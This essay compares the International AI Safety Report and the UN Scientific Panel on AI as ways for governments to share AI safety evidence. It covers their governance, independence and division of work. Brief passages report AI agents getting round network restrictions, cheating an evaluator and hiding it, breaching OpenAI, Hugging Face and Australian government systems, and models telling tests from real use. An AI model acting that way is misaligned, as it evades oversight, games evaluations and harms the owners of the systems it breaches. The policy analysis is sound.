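# Sharing AI safety evidence across governments: the aim of a single source of information and its limits

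## What is shared, and where the aim of a single source came from

On 17 May 2024 the UK government published the interim edition of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. In its press release for the launch, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, the government said the report would give policymakers across the globe "a single source of information" for their approaches to AI safety. It also acknowledged that AI experts disagreed about how capable current systems were and how those capabilities would develop. They differed too on the likelihood of extreme outcomes such as mass unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism or a loss of human control over the technology. The report lists slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress as positions that experts held. Given these disagreements, officials could not promise that governments would find one answer in the report.

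Evidence on AI safety is whatever helps a government judge what AI systems can do, what harm they cause or might cause, and which precautions work. Few governments can gather much of it alone. As of December 2026, they can consult two international scientific assessments. In these reports, experts judge and summarise existing research for policymakers but do no new experiments. Much of the most important evidence is in neither report, because companies and security agencies hold it.

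### From Bletchley to two assessments

The idea of a common report dates from the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, told delegates that the idea was inspired by how governments had set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to reach international consensus on science (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The IPCC, a UN body founded in 1988, brings scientists together to assess published climate research but does no research of its own. Governments approve its Summary for Policymakers line by line. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) consider this approval the most serious problem with the IPCC's independence.

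Twenty-nine countries, including the United States and China, attended the Bletchley summit along with the European Union, and the governments there agreed to a report with a narrow remit. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out the terms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would chair the report, which would cover the most capable AI models, and the UK would supply the secretariat. The writers would summarise the best existing research, without producing new material or making policy recommendations. The governments also expected the report to inform and complement work at the UN and at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. The terms do not include the phrase "single source". UK officials used it six months later to describe something larger than the summit had asked for.

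In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio says that more than 70 experts contributed to the interim edition. The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025 as the International AI Safety Report. By then Bengio was calling it a "common basis" for policymakers, in a statement included in the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*. The UK committed to running the secretariat until governments agreed on a long-term international home.

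Meanwhile the UN was building its own body. In September 2024, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024), a group of UN advisers called for a panel of AI scientists modelled on the IPCC. Member states promised one the same month in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) on 26 August 2025, without a vote. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they write a summary report that is relevant to policy but not prescriptive, and present it to the Global Dialogue, a yearly UN meeting where governments and other interested parties discuss how to govern AI. They may also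 write briefs on particular subjects. The Panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI.

For the second full International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) therefore had to decide what to leave to the UN. They covered only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what general-purpose AI can do. General-purpose AI means models and systems that can do many kinds of task, such as large language models. The report dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. The United States did not back the 2026 edition.

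The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. Bengio co-chairs the panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel offered governments "a shared evidence base", a more modest phrase than the one from 2024. On 21 September it published its first thematic brief, on AI agents that had broken into outside computer systems. Its next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

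### One document, one body of facts, one channel

People who want a "single source" may mean quite different things. The simplest version is one report that every government reads. The UK offered this in 2024, and a government gives up little by accepting it, since it can read the report without believing it.

One agreed body of facts is a more demanding aim, because governments would start from the same findings whichever publication they read. Much depends on who has to agree. Scientists and governments both sign off on the IPCC's summary. The UN Panel's findings need only the agreement of its members. The secretariat explains in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the UN neither reviews nor approves them. The members declare only a broad consensus and don't expect anyone to endorse every point.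 Whether governments accept the result is a political matter. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments attuned to political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. In Oweke's view, such institutions lose their authority if they fail to balance these needs.

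In a single channel, test results, warnings and incident reports would all pass through one body, which would decide who receives what. The governments at Bletchley did not ask Bengio's team to serve as that body. In a separate statement, they set themselves the ambition of sharing evaluation results with other countries "where relevant", according to the government text that Business MK reprinted.

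One can favour one of these and reject another. Tucker and colleagues see value in a UN report that all governments can use, but they object that the Panel smoothed over its members' disagreements. They want a single document that doesn't pretend there is a single body of facts. In September 2026, the United States and China announced a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents, days after President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82* describes. A government can evidently want a channel to a rival without wanting a common authority, although a channel between two states is much narrower than one for everybody.

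Governments can also agree on facts without a common document. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. The UN Panel reached much the same conclusion in July, so a minister who had read either report would have learned the same thing. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Bengio led both groups and both drew on published research.

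### Four kinds of evidence

How well any of these arrangements could work depends on the kind of evidence. Published research is the easiest to share, because anyone can read the studies, criticise them and try to repeat them. For example, the UN Panel cites the finding that AI models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. A government in East Africa can look up the studies behind this finding and check whether they cover the languages its citizens speak. Both international assessments consist mainly of published research.

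Evaluation results are findings from tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 several companies tested new models before release, could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. Such a result is hard to use without knowing what the testers tried and how much access they had. Developers largely design the tests themselves, and the UN Panel found that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, apart from some disclosures required by law.

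Two kinds of public body try to improve on that. The first is the AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. The UK set up the first such institute in 2023 with an initial £100 million, and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute. Its staff also help run the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report. The second is a regulator, the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by the research institute BISI, gave 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission's enforcement powers under the Act would begin. Legal status affects what each body can share. An institute without legal powers depends on companies' goodwill, which it may lose by sharing too freely, while a regulator can demand information but must handle it as the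 law prescribes.

Incident reports describe things that have already gone wrong. The best-known case of 2026 involved AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got round network restrictions and communicated across runs that were meant to stay separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reconstructed these events in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, using disclosures by the two companies and an investigation by the independent evaluator METR. The Panel observed that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. That is a reason to pool reports,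 even for those who see little value in annual assessments.

Even willing governments can find incident reports hard to pool, because laws and reporting schemes set their own thresholds for a "serious incident", the grave harm or security breach that someone has to report. Disclosure can also be slow. In September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had hacked into an Australian government agency in June. Any government that Australia had not told privately learned of the intrusion about three months after it happened.

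The remaining kind is secret or commercially confidential information. In 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit an early release of its GPT-5.6 model to trusted partners to allow time to assess its capabilities. It had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over national security concerns about what they could do in cyberattacks (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). Other governments could see that the restrictions existed, but the technical findings behind such a decision are harder to share, because findings detailed enough to justify it may also help an attacker. Companies also have reason to keep details of how they train a model secret, since those details are worth money to competitors.

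These categories overlap, because confidential evidence can be about any subject. The same evidence can also change status. What OpenAI's staff knew about the Hugging Face breach was at first internal to the company, was publicly disclosed in July, and by late September was material for a UN assessment.

### The evidence dilemma

Two months is quick for a scientific assessment but slow for responding to a security breach. This reflects a general difficulty that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve fast, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The UN Panel uses the same term but stresses only the danger of waiting, since it may be too late to decide by the time the evidence exists. This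 omission matters to a sceptical government, which may worry most about premature rules.

A yearly report can go out of date quickly. The UN Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. By a rough calculation, that length would grow between about 3.3 times ($2^{12/7}$) and eightfold ($2^{12/4}$) in the twelve months between two editions. The study covers one type of task and does not measure danger directly, but a government relying on last year's edition would be well behind on what the systems can do. Bengio's team and the UN Panel have both tried to shorten the gap. Bengio's team issued two brief updates between its 2025 and 2026 editions, the second of which was the Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025), and the UN Panel has its thematic briefs.

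Ressa told reporters in July that the UN Panel had required broad scientific consensus before it included a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This requirement makes the findings harder to dismiss, but it also means that governments hear of a new danger later, or from another source.

### The main views

There are three broad views on how governments should share this evidence. Some people want one assessment written for all governments. UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued for a common scientific body when the General Assembly approved the UN Panel's members, saying it would let all states engage "on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity (Euronews, 2026). Others prefer several assessments that divide the work, which is roughly what Bengio and colleagues chose when they narrowed their scope in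 2026. A third group would leave the judgement to national governments and let each share sensitive findings with partners it chooses. The Trump administration's conduct comes closest to this position.

The camps disagree about whether the same findings can serve governments with different interests, how an assessment should present findings that experts dispute, and what governments should do with evidence they cannot make public.

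## The case for one assessment written for all governments

Governments that negotiate over AI disagree about what the technology can do as well as about what they want from it. Supporters of a common assessment believe that scientists can settle many of the factual disputes, leaving diplomats free to argue over differences of interest. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the rulebook for what became the International AI Safety Report, gives the aim as "a shared, science-based, up-to-date understanding". In March 2026, Guterres told the first meeting of the UN Panel that its members' work would help decision-makers "move from competing claims to shared facts" (UN, *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

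Suppose two governments are negotiating a rule that developers must check, before releasing a model, whether it can help someone build a biological weapon. If one of them opposes the rule because its officials doubt that models can give such help, evidence from a report they trust might change their minds. If it opposes the rule because its own companies would bear the cost, the evidence will do little to change its position, but the other side will at least know that the dispute is about money.

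Bengio gave this argument some support at the UN briefing that launched the Panel's preliminary report on 1 July. Bengio said that economists who disagree about AI's effects typically expect AI to develop differently over the next few years. An apparent policy dispute can therefore start from a disagreement about facts. But these are facts about the future, and Bengio added that nobody knows what AI will be able to do even six months from now. Scientists can give every government the same set of plausible scenarios, but each government must still decide how much to spend on preparing for the worst of them.

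Ressa told the same briefing that differences between nations had not been the hardest part of the work. Scientists from every region had looked at the same evidence and reached the same conclusions, and Ressa hoped that governments could too. That is encouraging, though members who serve in a personal capacity give up little by agreeing, whereas a government that accepts a finding may have to make sacrifices as a result.

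Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, offers aviation as a precedent in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026). Finlay recalls that in 1944 governments set up a UN agency, ICAO, which replaced a patchwork of national rules with one framework, and that accident rates then fell dramatically. Finlay compares AI policy today to regulating road safety without crash tests or an agreed definition of a car. The precedent only partly supports the case, because ICAO gave governments a common framework of rules, whereas the UN Panel may not even recommend any.

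### Who gains, and why neither report gives advice

Governments that cannot study AI themselves should gain the most from a common assessment. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Without a common report, a ministry in a small country would depend heavily on what companies and powerful governments chose to tell it. The UN sent the Panel's findings to every government on the same morning, so delegates from poor and rich countries alike could read them before arriving in Geneva five days later.

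Governments that read the same assessment still differ in their ability to check it. The Panel describes most member states as dependent on systems that they cannot build, inspect or audit. If one of these governments distrusts a finding about a new model, it has no means of checking the finding, however clearly the scientists have written it up.

Supporters also see it as a strength that neither assessment recommends policies. A government that dislikes a recommendation has a motive to attack the science behind it. At the UN briefing, Ressa said that the lack of recommendations made the Panel's report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". Bengio distinguished truths from preferences and warned that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted", citing the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary. People who watched that wrangling had advised the Panel to keep its science separate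 from policy.

Several journalists in the room thought this restraint had drawbacks. Al Jazeera's correspondent asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release, hours after the US government had restored access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5. A reporter from the news agency AFP said that the IPCC had also begun by explaining the science, and that it hadn't worked. Bengio replied that the General Assembly had given the political task to the Global Dialogue, and that scientists could still campaign outside the Panel. His answer is fair but incomplete, because the Global Dialogue has no power to regulate or enforce anything either, so a finding can pass from one body to the other without leading to a decision.

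The co-chairs also found it hard to keep advice out of their remarks. Ressa told reporters that the most urgent shift in governance was from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it, and that the report was "very firm" on this. A government that opposes such regulation would recognise her statement as a recommendation. Guterres was blunter, telling governments "do not wait" when he presented the report with the co-chairs.

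In the Tech Policy Press article *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) makes a different complaint, that the attempt at neutrality is itself political. The Panel defines AI systems broadly as machine systems that perceive, learn and act. Salvaggio argues that this definition obscures the people who design and develop AI, more than the OECD and EU definitions it builds on, and that policies based on it will do the same. The charge is somewhat overstated, since Salvaggio acknowledges that the report elsewhere traces harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. But it does show that leaving out recommendations is not enough to make a report neutral.

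### How the International AI Safety Report is written

Under the 2024 rules, governments could advise on the International AI Safety Report but could not vote on it. Each country that had attended the Bletchley summit could nominate a representative to an Expert Advisory Panel of about 30 people, and the UN also nominated one. Bengio, as chair, appointed a separate group of writers from a range of backgrounds, along with senior advisers to guide them. The writers could use research that had not been peer reviewed, because the field moves quickly, but they had to choose high-quality sources and acknowledge their limitations.

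The nominees then reviewed the drafts. Under the rules, they met at least twice for each report. Bengio chaired the meetings, and the secretariat collected the nominees' comments and coordinated the edits. Bengio and the secretariat had to seek consensus, but if they could not reach it, Bengio decided. He also had the final word on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. The nominees saw a near-final version before publication, and anyone who still disagreed could have the objection recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

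No government can block a finding under this procedure, but a government that objects can record its view. The procedure leaves a great deal to one person's judgement. It also gives the host country more influence than a reader of the finished report might notice. The UK government owned the copyright in the first two versions and supplied the secretariat, which advised Bengio on whom to appoint. The rules covered only those two versions, and the UK planned to review its procedures before any further report.

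### How the UN Panel was chosen and how it works

<br>

The UN held an open call for candidates from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the Panel, or about 65 for each seat. The UN's *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* lists the three UN bodies that reviewed the applications: the telecommunications agency ITU, the cultural and scientific agency UNESCO, and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres then proposed 40 people, weighing expertise, discipline, region and gender, and giving "due consideration" to candidates nominated by governments. No country may have more than two members, and the United States and China each have two.

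The General Assembly appointed all 40 experts in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2. The United States had asked for the recorded vote and called the Panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no vote. Ukraine supported the initiative but was concerned about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia.

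The Panel's members first met on 3 March and had to devise their own working methods. Over the next three months they held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Ressa said the writing itself took "about a month and a half". The UN had expected to present the Panel's first annual report in Geneva, but the members published a preliminary report as a basis for wider consultation with outside experts. Much of the outside scrutiny will therefore come after publication, whereas the nominees for the International AI Safety Report comment before it is published.

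The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can also update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Its thematic briefs are faster than its annual reports because they get less scientific scrutiny. The Panel issued its September brief on the Hugging Face breach as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were gathering in New York. An unedited brief was probably more useful to a minister who needed to understand the incident that week than a polished one the following spring, but the minister should give it less weight than a report reviewed by outsiders.

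### How much control governments should have

The older bodies on which diplomats modelled the UN Panel give governments far more power. In both the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), a plenary of all member states sets the rules of procedure, including those on conflicts of interest. According to Tony Oweke's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, governments help to define the questions and review the drafts, experts assess the evidence and write the reports, and governments then approve the summaries for policymakers.

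| Body | What governments do | Who settles the final text | Length of cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Set the rules, help to define the questions, review drafts | Experts for the full report; governments for the summary, line by line | Six to seven years |
| IPBES | Set the rules, help to define the questions, review drafts | Experts for the full report; governments for the summary | About three years |
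| International AI Safety Report | Nominate advisers, who review drafts | The chair | About one year |
| UN Panel | Appoint the members through the General Assembly | The members | One year, with briefs in between |

Approval gives governments a stake in the result, since a state that has accepted a summary line by line cannot easily dismiss it afterwards. But approval takes time. If the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete kept doubling every seven months, the slower of the rates that the UN Panel cites, it would grow more than a thousandfold over the IPCC's six-year cycle ($2^{72/7} \approx 1{,}250$), too fast for any assessment on that cycle to keep up. Oweke adds that IPCC approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

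During the negotiations over the UN Panel, the blocs of states disagreed about how much of this model to keep. Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, reports that they wanted a larger part in nominating experts and a loose link through which governments could give the Panel administrative and governance guidance. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution without a process for setting the Panel's rules of procedure. That job fell to the Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs. Oweke's account comes from one side of the negotiations, but the resolution does lack such a process, which is why scientists with little experience of UN procedure had to write their own rules while writing their first report.

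An Oxford proposal, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), suggested a compromise in which an advisory council of 40 member states would sit alongside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts, with four working groups of about the same size. This would have given governments a formal role and the experts their own body, but the General Assembly created only the expert body.

It is hard to establish how much political support the Panel has lost because of this independence. The United States is the clearest loss, but approval rights might not have won it over, because its stated objection was to the UN handling the subject at all. It also declined to back the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which is not a UN document. A government with the right to approve a summary line by line can also use that right to weaken it. The more likely harm from independence is that governments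 ignore the reports, since a government that had no hand in a text can ignore it without having to explain why. The UK took the opposite view during the appointment debate, telling the General Assembly that trust in the Panel's independence and rigour was essential if governments were to make wide use of its reports.

### The dispute over the UN Panel's independence

The negotiators largely agreed that the Panel should be independent of big technology companies. Oweke questions whether it can be, given that four of its 40 members work mainly for large US technology firms. The UN's *Panel Members* page lists employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The EU (2025) regulation for its own scientific panel on AI is stricter. Under it, experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models, which would rule out all four. But much of the knowledge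 about advanced models is inside the companies that build them, so a panel without industry researchers might understand these models less well.

An event in New York on 21 September illustrates the difficulty. AFP asked about former employees of AI companies who had said that AI might kill everyone. One of them had left Google DeepMind in July. Joëlle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive and Panel member, answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Nothing suggests that Barral was speaking for the company, and Ressa and Bengio, who do not work for companies like it, also called for calmer discussion that day. But a listener could reasonably wonder how far working for Google DeepMind had shaped Barral's view of the risks of its products.

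The UN's safeguards consist mainly of duties on individual members. Each has promised, as a UN "expert on mission", not to take instructions from any government or other source. The Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count* notes that the founding resolution also obliges members to disclose conflicts of interest, but the public cannot see what they disclosed. The promise also doesn't cover the ordinary case of a member who favours an employer without being told to, because their salary or shares are at stake.

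The most detailed criticism comes from researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, including Virginia Dignum, who sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that readers have to take the Panel's independence on trust. The preliminary report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It gives no amounts or conditions, and does not separate money from help in kind. The researchers stress that they have no evidence of capture and do not doubt the integrity of the Panel's prominent members.

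The Panel's dependence on donors goes back to its founding resolution, which asked Guterres to arrange secretariat support "within existing resources". At a UN press conference in February 2026, a South African journalist pointed out that the UN had no spare resources and was warning that it might run out of money by July. Guterres was confident that the Panel would get funding. It did, and the secretariat has since acknowledged that the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without its donors. Tucker and colleagues propose pooling contributions so that nobody can link one government's money to a particular output.

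The critics also object that the secretariat sits within the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has policy aims of its own. Governments had anticipated this problem. According to Oweke, they did not want to entrust the secretariat to that office, because UN bodies compete for mandates and donations, and preferred to draw on a wider group of UN agencies. In the end, ITU and UNESCO supply some of the staff, but the office coordinates the work and its employees handle fundraising and communications. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has one protection that its critics do not mention, which is that the three people who helped to edit and draft the report come from the UN's university and answer to the Panel on content. This gives the Panel only part of the separation from the office that the critics want.

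Publishing every member's interests would go further than the IPCC does. As Tucker and colleagues explain, IPCC authors disclose their interests confidentially to a standing committee, the World Health Organization publishes members' interests before meetings and reports, and the European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable public database. They recommend a database like the agency's for the UN Panel, together with a standing committee and rules on when members must step aside. The committee seems more urgent than the database, because disclosures only make a difference if someone acts on them.

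Better rules on money and jobs would not address all of Tucker and colleagues' concerns. They also ask why the Panel gave so much room to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which some of its best-known members study, and less to the harms of existing systems. They point out that the Panel's claims about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them, even though the Panel itself warns about this reliance. In response, they want the Panel to publish how it selects topics, weighs evidence and decides what counts as consensus, and to treat disagreement more openly. The Panel could make these changes by itself, but changes to funding and the secretariat would need the member states and UN officials.

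The UN's response appears limited. Byline Times (2026) reported on 25 September that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, after the outlet covered the Panel's ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. As of early December, there is no public sign that the Panel has published its members' declarations or adopted new rules on conflicts.

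## The case for several assessments that divide the work

Stricter conflict-of-interest rules might make the UN Panel easier to trust, but not quicker or more expert. Some researchers doubt that any single body could do everything governments want from an assessment. In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on the question. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) draws on that discussion to argue that several bodies should share the work. The paper has 24 authors, who do not necessarily agree with every point. Two later helped write the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

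### Why one body might not be enough

A report needs the support of many governments to influence negotiations between them, but each additional government takes time to consult and brings its own priorities.

The more topics a single report covers, the harder it is to keep coherent. A report confined to the dangers of the most advanced models would frustrate governments that worry more about missing out on AI's economic benefits. Pouget and colleagues put many low-income countries in this group, along with China and France. Ireland's nominee recorded a related dissent, objecting that the tone of the 2024 interim edition was "excessively negative". Chapters on benefits might satisfy such governments, but they would slow the writers down and give everyone more to disagree about. The UK and the United States might also object that the additions diluted the discussion of risk.

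A report that uses only peer-reviewed sources will be easier to defend but out of date, because researchers often publish important work on advanced AI without waiting for peer review, and companies hold much of the newest data. If the writers accept other material, they have to vet it themselves, and companies may have commercial or legal reasons for sharing some results and withholding others.

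Scientists need independence to vet such material well, but governments are more likely to accept findings they helped to draft. Critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise.

These conflicts are good reasons not to put everything in one document, but weaker reasons to have two institutions, since one institution can publish several documents. In *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (May 2025), the Oxford initiative itself suggested how the UN could do this. Working groups would report twice a year and could release urgent reports as preliminary drafts, which a committee of experts would consider before the final version. The UN Panel's thematic briefs serve much the same purpose.

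Pouget and colleagues considered having the UN run both a political report and a scientific one. They advised against it because the UN would have to spread its resources across many AI issues and lacked a secretariat as knowledgeable as the UK's. They also feared that the political work would compromise the scientists' independence. Using separate institutions also means that one report would survive if the other lost its funding or political support. Even so, Pouget and colleagues thought a UN-led report would probably be the most viable option if only one process were possible.

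### The division they proposed and the one that emerged

Under the proposal, scientists and governments would write the UN's report together, as they do at the IPCC. A second body would report at least once a year, only on the risks of advanced AI. Independent academics would control the text of this second report, and governments might only endorse the list of questions.

| | Proposed in August 2024 | In place by December 2026 |
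|---|---|---|
| Control of the UN report | Scientists and governments together | The UN Panel's members |
| UN reporting cycle | Several years | One year, with briefs in between |
| Subject of the UN report | Many risks and benefits of AI | Many risks and benefits, excluding military uses |
| Control of the second report | Independent scientists | Bengio and the writing team |
| Host of the second report | A permanent international home | The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec |

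The second report has turned out much as they hoped, except that it still has no permanent host. None of the candidates they considered was ideal. The OECD had the best record of producing yearly technical reports, but it could hardly include China as an equal partner. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, would have avoided some of the geopolitics, but it often depends on funding for individual projects. The AI safety institutes had the technical knowledge but represented a small group of friendly, mostly wealthy countries.

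The UN, however, created roughly the kind of body that Pouget and colleagues had warned against. They feared that a purely scientific process at the UN would dilute the content on AI risks and lose the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. At a comparable body, the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, governments review reports but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues think this works partly because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions. The UN Panel gives governments even less control over the text, in a field that changes much faster.

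The fear of dilution looks mistaken so far, since Tucker and colleagues complain that the Panel gave catastrophic risk too much space. The UN has also worked faster than the proposal assumed, as its September brief on the Hugging Face breach showed, but partly because governments did not have to approve the text. Governments now have two yearly reports controlled by scientists, and nobody is producing the slower report that governments would help write. The two bodies therefore complement each other less than the proposal intended.

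### What each report covers

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope of their February 2026 report to emerging risks after extensive consultation. In the foreword, Bengio explains that careful analysis is especially useful in this area because uncertainty is high, and that the narrower scope would complement the UN Panel.

Bengio's team could not have agreed this boundary with the UN Panel's members, because the General Assembly appointed them only in the month the team's report came out. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does cover three of the four subjects the team dropped, with findings on discrimination, AI's use of energy and water, and surveillance and the right to privacy. It mentions copyright, the fourth, only in passing, once about legal clarity over training data and once in a list of laws that may need to adapt. A government that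 relied on the 2025 edition's section on copyright would find little in the UN report to replace it.

The division of subjects is also one-sided, because the UN Panel touches on all eight kinds of risk that the 2026 International AI Safety Report is organised around, from fraud and cyberattacks to labour markets and human autonomy. The two reports differ mostly in depth. Biological and chemical risks get seven pages in the Safety Report, while the UN Panel deals with them mainly in a short entry on gaps in the evidence. A minister could sensibly read the UN report for an overview and the Safety Report for detail on the gravest risks, but the UN Panel doesn't suggest this. It describes other assessments in general as valuable but limited by geography, subject or lack of continuity, and names the Safety Report only in its list of references.

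### A different division, by task

Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who helped to write the 2026 International AI Safety Report, would divide the work by task. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) distinguishes producing evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus about it. Bommasani considers Bengio's report the best available synthesis and thinks it should remain a synthesis. The report can record where experts already agree, but its writers have no time to organise the long discussions that might lead experts to agree.

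Bommasani wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, to organise those discussions. It could start with a working group that meets throughout the year, a special track for papers, and debates accompanied by surveys of researchers. Suitable questions would be narrow and technical. For example, the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to use "state of the art" evaluations, but researchers have not agreed which evaluations qualify. They also disagree about whether the computing power used to train a model is a good measure of risk. The Biden administration used this measure in 2023, when it required developers to report safety test results for models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations.

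NeurIPS relies heavily on the AI industry for money, and many of its participants work in the industry. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this much as it handles conflicts of interest in paper review. That seems optimistic, because a reviewer with a conflict can step aside from one paper, but a company that would fall under a proposed threshold has an interest in the whole discussion.

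The proposal predates the UN Panel, but its warning about parallel efforts also applies to the panel. Bommasani notes that such efforts are usually harmless in research but may hinder consensus, because separate groups can diverge. On this view, governments can benefit from several syntheses of the evidence but should be wary of several bodies each announcing a consensus. The Royal Society's *UN role in international AI governance* suggests dividing the work differently. The UN might do better to bring AI safety institutes together than to copy the IPCC, because evidence on AI changes faster than evidence on climate.

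### Whether two reports are two sources

When two assessments reach the same conclusion, a government may feel more confident in it. How much more confident depends on how independently the two groups worked.

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* lists 92 authors, including four of the UN Panel's 40 members. They are Bengio, Balaraman Ravindran, who was India's nominee, and the computer scientists Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who were senior advisers. A fifth Panel member, Hoda Heidari, worked on the 2025 edition. The UK government's July 2025 notice about the report lists Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat, as the UN's nominee. Most of these people only advised on the Safety Report. Bengio's position matters far more, because he had the final say on that report and jointly led the work on the UN Panel's.

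The citations overlap less than the people do. The report by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists 386 references, and only three are to Bengio's series. Two of these are the same report entered twice, and the third is the first short update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The Panel's text cites the series eight times, sometimes for important claims. It relies on Bengio's 2026 report for the evidence dilemma, for the point that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, and for its judgement that current governance instruments are insufficient. On these points, a government that reads both reports is partly reading the same source twice. Even where neither group cites the other, both may rely on the same studies and company disclosures, so an error in a widely used study could appear in both reports.

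An example with invented numbers shows why independence between assessments matters. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a careful assessment would endorse it 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. One endorsement raises the probability that the claim is true to 75% (odds of $0.9/0.3 = 3$ to 1). A second endorsement from an independent group raises it to 90% (9 to 1). If the second group followed the first in half of all cases, the probability would be about 81%, and if it always did so, the second report would add nothing.

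The real UN Panel falls between these extremes. Thirty-six of its members had no part in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, including experts from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Russia, countries that had no nominees on the report. These members could have objected to a finding they thought weak.

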